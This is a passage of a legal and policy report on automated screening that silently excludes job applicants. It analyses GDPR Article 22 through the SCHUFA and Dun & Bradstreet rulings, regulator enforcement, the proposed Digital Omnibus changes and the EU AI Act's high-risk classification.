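# Recourse for people screened out by an AI system without their knowledge

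## How automated screening removes people without telling them

Automated screening is the use of software to score, rank or filter people before a human decides about them. Employers use it to reduce job applications to a number that a recruiter can read, and lenders and landlords use it to screen borrowers and tenants. The software (a screening system) usually comes from a specialist company, the vendor, and the organisation that runs it on applicants is the deployer. When a thousand people apply for one job, nearly all of them will fail to advance whatever the method. This is called non-selection, and it includes both applicants the employer rejects outright and those ranked so low that nobody looks at their applications. With automated screening, many of these people never learn that a system assessed them or what it concluded. This silent exclusion creates its own legal problem, because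 a right to challenge a decision is of little use to someone who does not know about the decision.

### How common it is

Nobody has a good count of how many people automated screening removes. The most useful recent figures for the United States come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, the American association of human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025. (The text gives 1,908 respondents, the method note 1,722.) Of the respondents, 39% said that their HR function used AI, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers also tend to attract more applications, so the chance that such software handles a given application is probably higher than 27%. But "AI in recruiting" includes writing job postings and scheduling interviews,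 which don't screen anyone out, and it may well exclude simple yes/no filters, which can reject many applicants.

Careers websites report much higher numbers, but these disagree with each other. MyPerfectResume surveyed 1,000 hiring managers. According to Workplace Journal's *AI now plays decisive role in hiring process, study finds* (2026), 73% of employers used AI in hiring decisions, and 65% of the managers said it rejected applicants before any review. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports on a 2026 Resume Genius survey of hiring managers, in which nearly 80% used AI somewhere in recruitment. Only 19% said it screened people out by rules that humans had set, and 6% said it could advance or reject people with limited human review. The 65% and 6% figures seem unlikely to describe the same practice. Differences in question wording must account for much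 of the gap, and neither figure is strong evidence.

British figures have the same problem. Onrec reports that a 2024 survey by the CIPD, the professional body for HR, put the use of AI or machine learning at 31%. Yet a later survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, found that 37% automated rejections entirely. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, cites Zinc's result in *Meaningful human involvement*.

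In a 2021 survey by Fuller and colleagues of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, over 90% of those whose company already had a recruitment management system said it was used to screen or rank applicants. The figure is now dated but still often repeated, sometimes without that restriction. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) includes the restriction, while *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey for the claim that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. In the same survey, 88% agreed that qualified candidates are screened out because their résumés do not match the job description exactly.

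### Where people drop out

A person can be excluded from a hiring process before they apply. Advertising platforms use software to choose which users see a vacancy, and *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites studies in which women saw fewer advertisements for high-paying or technical jobs. Someone who never saw the advertisement does not apply, so they have no rejection to complain about.

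Automated screening can also remove people without telling them when recruiters search a database instead of waiting for applications. Galdón-Clavell audited the job-placement service of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which searches its register of job seekers with a commercial platform called TalentClue. An analyst at the agency turns an employer's requirements into keywords and filters, which can include age and gender. TalentClue returns a subset of profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist from them. The agency doesn't record the keywords or which people in the register were missing from the results, and the vendor doesn't disclose how the matching works. A job seeker whose profile uses a different word for their trade than the analyst's keyword may therefore miss vacancies repeatedly, and neither the job seeker nor the agency could find out afterwards.

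For people who do apply, the first obstacle is often a yes-or-no question. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers call these "kill questions" and use them to filter out applicants who lack, for example, the right to work in the country or a required qualification. The ICO holds that the result is not a "decision", because the software applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate the applicant. That is a reasonable reading of the word, but it means that applicants rejected this way fall outside the protections that British law attaches to automated decisions.

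An applicant can also be screened out because software misread their CV. A parser is a program that extracts information from a CV and sorts it into fields such as employer, job title and dates. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a multidisciplinary survey from 2023, describes how this extraction feeds the scoring of people against job descriptions. If the parser reads straight across a two-column page, or files a job under education, the mistake carries into every later calculation. The applicant can see the document they uploaded but not the extracted fields, so they have no sign that anything is wrong.

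When most people speak of rejection by algorithm, they mean the stage at which applicants are scored against a cutoff (the score or rank below which they do not advance). Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of one vendor, pymetrics, whose applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. In the version the researchers analysed, a score below 0.5 becomes "do not recommend", which happened to 41.8% of applications on average. Because a position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read them all, the researchers treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. Another vendor, Eightfold, scores candidates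 from zero to five. Both sides agree on this in a lawsuit whose other allegations the company denies (Fortune, 2026).

An application that passes the cutoff may still go unopened. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that matching software returns an ordered list, not a separate yes or no for each person, and that recruiters give disproportionate attention to the top of the list. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) drew on work with the HR officers of a large European company. The officers chose how to sort the candidates, sometimes just by surname, and aimed to spend one minute on each. Some officers went through the whole pool, and others went through only part of it.

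Alvarez and colleagues model these two habits as different problems. In the "best-*k*" problem, the recruiter scores everybody and takes the *k* highest. In the "good-*k*" problem, the recruiter goes down the list, takes each person whose score is at least some minimum ψ, and stops on reaching *k*. If *k* is 1 and two candidates meet the minimum, under good-*k* the one who comes first gets the place, even if the other would have scored higher. This happens because the recruiter stops once the place is filled, and it can happen even if the recruiter is neither tired nor prejudiced.

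### A thousand applications

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for one job. The screening system scores them all, and 800 fall below the cutoff. The recruiter works down the ranked list of the remaining 200, opens 60, finds enough people to interview, and stops.

These numbers are invented but plausible. In the hiring data behind *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, a 2025 study, an average posting attracted 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the initial screening, about 7 passed the first interview, and around 2 received offers. Time alone explains much of this, since at a minute each, 200 applications take more than three hours to review and 1,000 take nearly seventeen.

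A rule excluded the 800 because their scores were too low. The other 140 passed, so no rule excluded them, and nobody opened their applications, so no person rejected them either. Nothing in the employer's criteria separates the applicant at rank 60 from the applicant at rank 61. If somebody at rank 12 had withdrawn that morning, the recruiter would have opened the application at rank 61 too. It is therefore hard to say whether the 140 were subject to a "decision" of the kind covered by Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law.

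The ICO describes a similar real-world case. An employer's tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejection of the reds a solely automated decision (one without meaningful human involvement), even though a human clicked the button. So in one hiring round, some applicants can be judged by a person and others only by the tool, even though the written procedure is the same for everyone.

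### What a challenge needs

To contest a decision is to challenge it before someone who has the power to change it. Anyone in the example who wants to do so needs five things, in this order:

1. knowledge that the employer used a screening system;
2. a record of what the system did with the application;
3. a reason for the result;
4. a reviewer with power to change it;
5. a remedy that arrives in time.

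A record of a decision is easily confused with the reason for it. An applicant who sees the record "Score 0.47, cutoff 0.50" cannot tell whether the score was low because of thin experience or because the parser lost four years of employment. Only the parser error would give grounds for complaint. For the 140, even a record is harder to provide, because it would have to include the order of the list and the point at which the recruiter stopped. They were screened out because 60 other people ranked higher, so no fact about the applicant alone would explain the outcome.

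The ICO's test for meaningful human involvement also works well for judging a reviewer, who should have the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter the result before it takes effect. A help desk that can only resend the rejection email does not qualify. Timing matters too, because once the employer has filled the post, a reviewer who agrees that the parser made a mistake can offer only an apology or a place in the next round. Some errors also affect later applications. Pymetrics stored the results of its games and reused them for any further application within 330 days, so a bad session could count against a person at other employers.

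Knowledge comes first because the other four help only people who ask. Suppose the parser garbled the CV of one of the 800 applicants. The employer keeps full logs, can explain any score, and has a senior recruiter who can restore an application within two days. The applicant receives an email saying that other candidates were a closer match. She assumes that someone read her CV and preferred another, because that is what such emails have traditionally meant. She does not write back, so neither the logs nor the recruiter can help her.

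The ICO found in its inquiries that many employers had standard procedures for contesting recruitment decisions and for human intervention. But most of the privacy information it reviewed was too general to tell candidates how the employer processed their data, and many employers did not tell candidates about automated decisions because they had not realised they were making them. The ICO adds that candidates would know a tool was in use because this was self-evident from the process. That is true of somebody who has just played a psychometric game, but much less obviously true of somebody who uploaded a CV, and neither would know from the process that the score would decide the outcome. The complaint against Eightfold goes further and alleges that applicants "may not even know Eightfold exists", as quoted in HRD's *Lawsuit claims AI recruiter compiled covert files on job candidates*.

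Many job seekers suspect automated screening even when no one tells them about it. In a survey of more than 1,000 job seekers by the job site Monster, 77% worried that software filtered out their résumé before a human saw it, according to Built In. Such suspicion can lead to a lawsuit. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after more than 100 rejections, and he pointed to some that arrived within an hour of his application or outside business hours. The court counted this timing among the facts that made his inference of automated screening plausible, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. But an employer could remove that clue by scheduling its rejections for later, during business hours.

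Even an applicant who correctly guesses that no human read their application does not know what to ask for unless they can tell why it went unread. If the employer in the example hires one person, the other 999 receive the same email. The guess would be right for 940 of them and wrong for 59. Among the 940, those below the cutoff need somebody to check their score, while the other 140 need somebody to open their file.

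### Individual and collective recourse

Individual recourse reopens one person's case, and the employer corrects a garbled CV, runs the score again or has a recruiter read the application. In collective recourse, a regulator, an association or a class of claimants acts for many people at once. This is especially useful in cases of silent exclusion because it can begin before the people affected know they were screened out.

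In 2025 the ICO wrote to 37 employers without needing a complaint from any applicant. It found them through web searches and customer stories on vendors' websites. Most of the employers thought the rules on automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them. The ICO's *Introduction* to the findings reports that the regulator concluded 16 of them were probably making such decisions, and that all 16 agreed to act on its recommendations. The ICO had picked employers that looked likely to use these tools, so 16 out of 37 is not an estimate for employers in general. The exercise was voluntary, and the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* describes it as "not an audit or investigation". It examined organisational processes, not outcomes for individual people. Future applicants may well benefit, but the exercise does not reopen applications that were already rejected.

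People can learn through litigation that software may have screened them out. Under a 2025 court ruling in Mobley's case, other affected applicants would receive notice of the claim and a chance to join it. Workday had stated in its filings that 1.1 billion applications "were rejected" using its software in the relevant period, so the group could include hundreds of millions of people, according to Law and the Workplace (2025). The figure counts rejections made with Workday's tools, whether or not an algorithm made the decision.

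Collective recourse handles individual results badly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, a 2026 paper, points out that group statistics can show that a system disadvantages a protected group without showing which decisions were unfair or what drove them. If the 1,000 applicants in the example are 500 men and 500 women, and 125 men and 75 women pass the cutoff, the selection rates are 25% and 15%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.6, well under the 0.8 below which American guidelines treat a difference as evidence of adverse impact. If women had passed at the men's rate, 50 more of them would have got through, but the ratio doesn't show which 50 of the 425 women below the cutoff those would have been.

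## GDPR Article 22 and the court rulings that define it

Article 22 of the GDPR is the European Union's general rule on decisions software makes about people without human involvement. It has applied since 2018 but does not define its main terms. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations bind national courts, first ruled on it in December 2023, in a case that began with a refused loan. A second ruling, in February 2025, came from a refused phone contract. Anyone who applies the article to hiring therefore has to argue by analogy to credit cases.

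Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person the data describes, and the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. When someone applies for a job, the employer is a controller. The vendor of the screening system may also be a controller, or it may only process data on the employer's instructions.

### The parts of the article

Article 22(1) gives the data subject a right "not to be subject to" a certain kind of decision. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the judges drew three conditions from the wording and required all of them:

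1. there is a decision;
2. it rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling;
3. it has legal effects for the person or affects them "similarly significantly".

Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work or their reliability. Scoring applicants on how well they would do a job fits that definition. Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble that guides interpretation but is not a rule, lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as examples of covered decisions. The legislators therefore had hiring in mind, although they did not explain how much human intervention would take a case outside the article.

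A controller may still make such a decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the data subject has given explicit consent. Even then, the controller may not base the decision on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless further conditions are met.

A controller that relies on contract or consent must provide safeguards, which must at least give the person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the controller relies on a law, that law must set out suitable safeguards. Recital 71 adds a right to an explanation of the decision, which Article 22 does not include. The CJEU addressed this difference in its second ruling.

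### Which rights work without a request

Articles 13 and 14 require a controller to disclose that it makes automated decisions of this kind, and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the controller collects the data from the person, and Article 14 applies when it gets the data from somewhere else. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to the same information on request, along with their personal data.

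| Provision | What the employer must do | Must the applicant ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | Disclose automated decisions and their logic when it collects data from the applicant | No |
| Article 14(2)(g) | Disclose the same when it gets the data elsewhere | No |
| Article 22(1) and (2) | Make no such decision unless an exception applies | No |
| Article 22(3) | Let the applicant reach a human, state a view and contest the decision | Yes |
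| Article 15(1)(h) | Confirm that it uses the applicant's data, hand it over and explain the logic | Yes |

An applicant who makes no request still has a right to a notice and a right not to be rejected unlawfully. The Article 13 notice comes when the employer collects the data. For most applicants, it is a privacy policy linked from the application form that describes what may happen to applicants in general. Unlike American credit law, which requires a notice after some refusals, these provisions don't require the employer to write again after the decision to tell a particular applicant that software made it.

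An employer will also fail to give the required notice of automated decisions if it mistakenly believes its recruiters make them. The ICO found many British employers in this position. They are breaking the law, but their applicants have no way of noticing.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay from how people with similar characteristics behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

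OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU. The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023, more than five years after the complaint, and the Wiesbaden court still had to decide the case itself. Few job applicants could wait that long, and employers would not usually hold a vacancy open until then.

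The Wiesbaden court had seen that there would be a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its logic, because it had made no decision. The bank would have that duty but could not fulfil it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Many employers are in the bank's position, since they receive a score from a vendor without knowing how the vendor's model produced it.

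The CJEU treated the score itself as the decision. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. For the remaining condition, the effect on the person, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". When a third party "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is already a decision under Article 22. The judges reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid the article by having one firm produce the score and another issue the refusal.

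The SCHUFA score met the test because a bad score nearly always prevented a loan, even though a good one did not guarantee it. A hiring cutoff is similar, since failing it ends the application even though passing it doesn't guarantee a job.

Oddly, under this test, whether a score is a decision depends on what somebody else does with it. A vendor could sell identical software to two employers and be making decisions for the one whose recruiters follow the score, but not for the one whose recruiters treat it as a hint. Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at Bird & Bird, argue in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that a score falls outside Article 22 if lenders give significant weight to other factors. In their experience, credit agencies' contracts usually tell lenders to do this, so they consider the factual premise of the judgment questionable.

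But the CJEU relied on what banks did, and a contract shows only what the parties agreed. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns in *GDPR ruling has commercial implications for credit reference agencies* that a clause requiring a "human in the loop" may not protect an agency if the outcome always follows the score. Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the court in this case, had proposed a test that refers to practice explicitly. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, he would have asked whether the third party draws strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice". Boardman and Lölfing are right that the ruling doesn't cover every score, but a disclaimer in the contract will not by itself exempt one.

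In a single paragraph of the judgment, the CJEU held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, and that a breach does not depend on anyone invoking it. That paragraph may be the most important part of the judgment for people rejected without their knowledge. If the "right not to be subject to" were only a right to object, it would not help them, because they would not know to exercise it. Under the court's reading, an employer whose software unlawfully rejects 800 people has broken the law 800 times, even if none of them ever complains. This gives a regulator grounds to act even when the people affected are unaware, although someone still has to find the breach.

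### Dun & Bradstreet: what an explanation must contain

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, notes that her credit score was good, which may explain why she pursued such a small contract through several courts and authorities. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the agency had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. When she tried to enforce that decision, another court had to determine what the agency must disclose, and it referred the question to the CJEU.

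The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Supplying the algorithm is not enough, because few people could follow it. According to the commentary, a detailed account of every step would fail for the same reason.

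The CJEU derived this from the purpose of the right of access. People need the information in order to use their other rights, above all the rights to state their view and contest the decision, and nobody can contest a result without knowing what produced it. In this way the right to an explanation, which the legislators had put only in the recital, became part of Article 15(1)(h). (The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation.)

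The judges also held that it might be appropriate to explain a decision by telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. The commentary presents it as part of what the controller must provide, but the press release's wording, "could in particular be appropriate", is weaker and leaves a controller free to explain the decision in another way.

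Suppose the parser did lose four years of employment for the applicant who scored 0.47 against a cutoff of 0.50. An explanation that met the CJEU's standard would show her which data the system had used, and she would see that her longest job was missing. A counterfactual explanation might help less, because she needs to see the data before it is of much use. If she learned only that four more years of experience would have taken her over the cutoff, she could easily read that as a comment on her career rather than as evidence of a fault.

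Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its logic was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that if a controller believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

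This is fairer than letting the company judge its own claim, but it adds another procedure before an applicant learns anything, and the authority may still withhold the details she needs. A vendor can probably delay the process by claiming secrecy, and the employer will usually have hired someone by the time the authority rules.

### How authorities applied the rulings in 2025

In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority decided a complaint that the privacy organisation noyb had initiated. A consumer had applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. According to datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection site, the authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part in the rejection. The supplier had relied on a score called RiskIndicator from the credit agency KSV1870.

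The authority found that KSV1870 had made an automated decision by producing a score that led directly to the refusal, as in SCHUFA. No exception applied, because KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no law authorised the scoring, and the consumer had not consented. The authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating scores about this consumer for use in automated decisions unless the consumer agrees. The supplier had also made an automated decision, but the authority accepted that this was necessary for entering into a contract and reprimanded the supplier only for telling the consumer too little.

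An employer that screens applicants would presumably compare itself to the supplier, because it too is deciding whether to enter into a contract. A hiring vendor could be in KSV1870's position, but only if it is a controller in its own right. A vendor that scores CVs purely on the employer's instructions probably isn't a controller. A company that keeps applicants' results and reuses them for other employers, as pymetrics did for 330 days, looks more like a credit agency, and might struggle to find an exception that applies under European law.

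The speed of the rejection also suggested automation, as it did for Derek Mobley in his case against Workday, but did not prove it. The authority could establish that the decision was automated because it had the power to find out how the companies' process worked, which neither the consumer nor a rejected applicant has.

On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for answering rejected credit card applicants with boilerplate instead of explaining the logic behind its automated decisions. The fine was not for the automated rejections themselves. It therefore helps applicants who ask for an explanation more than those who never do, unless the prospect of such fines persuades companies to write better notices for everyone.

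Access requests can reveal more when many people make them together. Noyb coordinated requests by 2,440 people to another credit agency, CRIF. It evaluated more than 40,000 records of queries about these people, which showed that CRIF had passed on over 28,000 scores. A trade union or an association of job seekers could do the same with a widely used hiring vendor. Each person would still have to take part, but nobody would need to know beforehand that the vendor had scored them.

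All of these cases concern credit or consumer contracts. *Impact of the CJEU's Schufa judgment on the use of AI*, by the law firm CMS, applies SCHUFA to human resources by analogy from the credit case and cites no ruling about a job applicant. The analogy is good for applicants below a cutoff but gets weaker for those ranked higher.

### The 800 below the cutoff

Article 22 almost certainly applies to the 800 applicants below the cutoff in the running example. The screening system evaluated them without human involvement, and a low score ended the application in every case, whereas "almost all" cases sufficed in SCHUFA. Recital 71 names automated recruiting as an example of a decision with a significant effect, so an employer seems to have only a weak argument that losing the chance of one job among many is not significant, particularly for someone who would not have got it anyway.

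The employer would then need an exception, and consent is unlikely to qualify. Boardman and Lölfing point out that consent to credit scoring is not freely given if refusing it harms the person. An applicant who must accept automated screening or give up the job is no freer to refuse. That leaves necessity for a contract, and there are two disagreements about that exception.

One question is whether rejecting people can be necessary for entering into a contract, since the employer will never have a contract with the 800 people it rejected. At least one regulator thinks it can, because the Austrian authority accepted the exception for the energy supplier's refusal. The employer can also argue that it cannot sensibly choose anyone without turning others down.

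The other disagreement is about the word "necessary". On a strict reading, an automated decision is not necessary if a person could have made it. At one minute per application, one recruiter could review 1,000 applications in about seventeen hours, which is tedious but possible in a working week. Reviewing 100,000 would take about 1,667 hours, so an employer with that many could argue far more convincingly that automation is necessary. The strict reading therefore gives applicants to small employers more protection than applicants to very large ones, where automated screening affects the most people.

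If the employer can't rely on the exception, the rejections were unlawful from the start, whether or not anyone complained. If it can, the rejections were lawful, and the 800 applicants keep only the safeguards, which they must ask for. The exception therefore moves the burden of acting from the employer to the applicants, even those who don't know that software rejected them.

The ICO does not count yes-or-no filters as decisions, and it is unclear whether an EU court would agree. The CJEU asked what an act does to the person, a test that would cover an applicant rejected for a single wrong tick. However, Recital 71 describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects", which supports the ICO because a fixed rule does not evaluate personal aspects. Still, the CJEU's insistence on a broad meaning of "decision" makes coverage somewhat more likely.

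### The 140 whom nobody opened

The 140 applicants passed the cutoff, but the recruiter stopped at rank 60 and never reached them. It is much harder to say whether their low rank was a decision under Article 22.

The case for treating a rank as a decision is that, because the software ranked these 140 applicants low, nobody read their applications. The recruiter decided to stop reading but knew nothing about anyone below that point, so the software's assessment was the only one they received. If a rank does not count as a decision, an employer could abolish its cutoff, let recruiters read from the top until they tire, and take all 940 unread applicants outside Article 22 without changing the outcome for any of them. The CJEU rejected a narrow reading in SCHUFA because it would have allowed a similar manoeuvre.

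The counterargument is that no rule excluded the 140, and the application at rank 61 would have been read if one higher-ranked applicant had withdrawn. It is hard to say that a rank plays a "determining role", as SCHUFA requires, when its effect depends on chance events such as a withdrawal. Applications also went unread long before software existed. A recruiter who reads paper applications in order of arrival and stops at the sixtieth leaves the rest unread, and nobody would call that an automated decision.

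The comparison with paper applications is weaker than it looks, because ranking applicants by predicted suitability assesses them, while ordering them by arrival does not. The 140 would also differ in this way from applicants at the European company that Alvarez and colleagues studied, where some officers sorted candidates by surname. An applicant called Zimmermann might go unread there too, but without the software having evaluated her.

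The objection about chance is stronger, but mostly for applicants ranked near the point where reading stopped. Someone at rank 61 narrowly missed being read and would have been read on another day. Someone at rank 190 would have gone unread on nearly any day, so the rank decided the outcome about as firmly as a low score decided OQ's loan application. Article 22 does not provide for degrees of coverage, so a court would have to draw a line somewhere in the list or treat all 140 alike. Given how broadly the CJEU reads "decision", the better argument is that the 140 are covered, but an employer could contest it in good faith.

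Even if Article 22 covers rankings, a rank is harder to explain than a score. The employer could tell the applicant ranked 61st which data the system used. But to explain what would have changed her result, it would have to describe how she compared with the people above her, whose data is also protected. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an employer that withheld the comparison for this reason would have to submit the material to the data protection authority or a court. It could avoid most of this problem by telling her the score of the last application the recruiter opened, without naming the applicant.

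If Article 22 does not cover the 140 applicants, they can still request their personal data under Article 15, because that right does not depend on Article 22. SCHUFA, for example, gave OQ her score while denying that it had made a decision about her. An applicant could learn her score the same way, but the employer would have no clear duty to explain how the system produced it.

### The 60 and the recruiter's minute

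The recruiter opened 60 applications and chose some of the applicants for interview. Whether a one-minute look makes the decision human depends partly on what Article 22 is supposed to guarantee.

An employer can argue that Article 22 protects people from decisions made without a human but does not guarantee that the human will be careful. Recruiters skimmed CVs long before they had scores, and a hasty rejection by a person is still a human decision. The system had not rejected any of the 60 applicants, since all of them had passed the cutoff. The recruiter could see the whole application and could choose rank 48 over rank 3. On Boardman and Lölfing's reading, the score was one factor among several.

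Critics of quick reviews argue that a human who merely confirms the score adds nothing. CMS holds that the person making the final decision needs the expertise and time to review the automated assessment properly. The ICO similarly demands that reviewers have authority, discretion and competence. The SCHUFA ruling also supports the critics, because the CJEU found it enough that refusals followed low scores in almost all cases. The court did not ask whether a bank employee had looked at the loan application, and a person's presence at the end of the process did not stop the score from counting as an automated decision.

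The employer has the stronger argument about the 60 applicants the system let through. The recruiter rejected some of them, so the cutoff alone did not decide the outcome. The argument would be weaker if the recruiter interviewed the 10 highest scorers in every round and rejected the other 50, because the minute spent on each application would then have changed nothing.

The same minute of review would count for less among the lower-scored applicants. Suppose the employer, worried about Article 22, tells the recruiter to glance at the 800 as well before rejecting them, and the recruiter restores four. The outcome would match the score for 796 of the 800, or 99.5%, and a court could well conclude that the score determined the outcome. If the recruiter restored 80, the figure would be 90%. The CJEU set no threshold, and CMS notes that the court left open how strong a score's influence must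 be.

A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the recruiter was careless either, since a diligent reviewer would agree with an accurate system most of the time. Better evidence would be how the recruiter handled applications that the system got wrong, such as the CV with the missing four years. The recruiter could have noticed that mistake only by opening the original document, because the extracted fields and red label didn't show it.

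### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments intended to simplify EU data and technology rules. It would change Article 22 in two ways that matter to applicants.

The Commission wanted the law to state that solely automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moves the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The conditions would remain, so the change may make little practical difference where an employer clearly meets or fails them. It could matter more in doubtful cases, because the CJEU relied on the current structure when it held that the prohibition applies without anyone having to invoke it.

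The Commission's other change would let a decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could also have made it. The employer with 1,000 applications would no longer have to explain why its staff could not spend seventeen hours reading them. Companies would gain certainty about when they may automate, which was the Commission's stated aim. But the 800 would lose their best argument against the contract exception, which is the strict reading of "necessary".

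The Council, which represents the member states' governments, reversed the structural change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. A later version, dated 21 May 2026 and printed in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions except under specific conditions. But its explanatory recital keeps the point about necessity, that the possibility of a human decision "does not prevent" an automated one. The recital adds that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should choose the less intrusive one.

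The same text deals with information and access. The Commission had proposed to exempt some controllers from giving the Article 13 notice where people can be expected to know the basic facts already, as a craftsman's clients do. The recital rules out this exemption for employment, so employers would still have to give the notice.

Access requests are less secure. The Commission's draft treated requests for purposes other than data protection as an abuse, which could have included a rejected applicant's request for evidence of discrimination. Under the May version, the controller would have to demonstrate an abusive intention, but the examples include an intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". An employer facing a lawsuit might well try to use that phrase against an applicant who requests her score. In a European Trade Union Institute study, researchers concluded that the Commission's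 proposal weakens employees' data protection rights, as Turki (2026) reports in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed their negotiating position. The recital may have changed between May and October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* names the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies as the main points of the agreement, and does not mention Article 22.

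The European Parliament has to agree to any change, and its draft leans towards stronger protection. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties side. Negotiations cannot begin until the Parliament settles its position, which it had not done when the Council announced its own. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's talks paused after a split inside its largest group, the centre-right EPP. Until the institutions agree on a new text, the current Article 22 remains in force, and employers relying on the contract exception still have to show that automated rejection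 was necessary.

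## The EU AI Act and the United Kingdom's new rules

GDPR Article 22 applies only when no human takes a meaningful part in a decision, so an employer can avoid it by having a recruiter properly review each application. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, has two provisions that also cover decisions in which a human takes a meaningful part. One requires organisations that use certain AI systems to tell people that they are subject to them, and the other gives people a right to an explanation of the system's part in a decision. The duty to tell people starts in December 2027, and it is unclear whether the right to an explanation has started.

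The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. In February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with rules that make automated rejection easier to justify. But the ICO reads the new rules as requiring employers to tell each rejected applicant about the decision.

### How recruitment and credit scoring become high-risk

The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product or safety component covered by EU product-safety law, or if it has a use listed in Annex III. The employment entry in Annex III covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It therefore includes systems that can screen people out before they apply, by not showing them the advertisement. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness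 are also high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. Private tenant screening has no entry of its own, so a landlord's software would probably be covered only if it counted as credit scoring.

A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people, including software that scores applicants, never qualify for this exemption. A vendor might still claim it for a CV parser sold separately, even though the parser's mistakes affect the score.

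The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the final version is due by August 2027.

### A notice for everyone and an explanation on request

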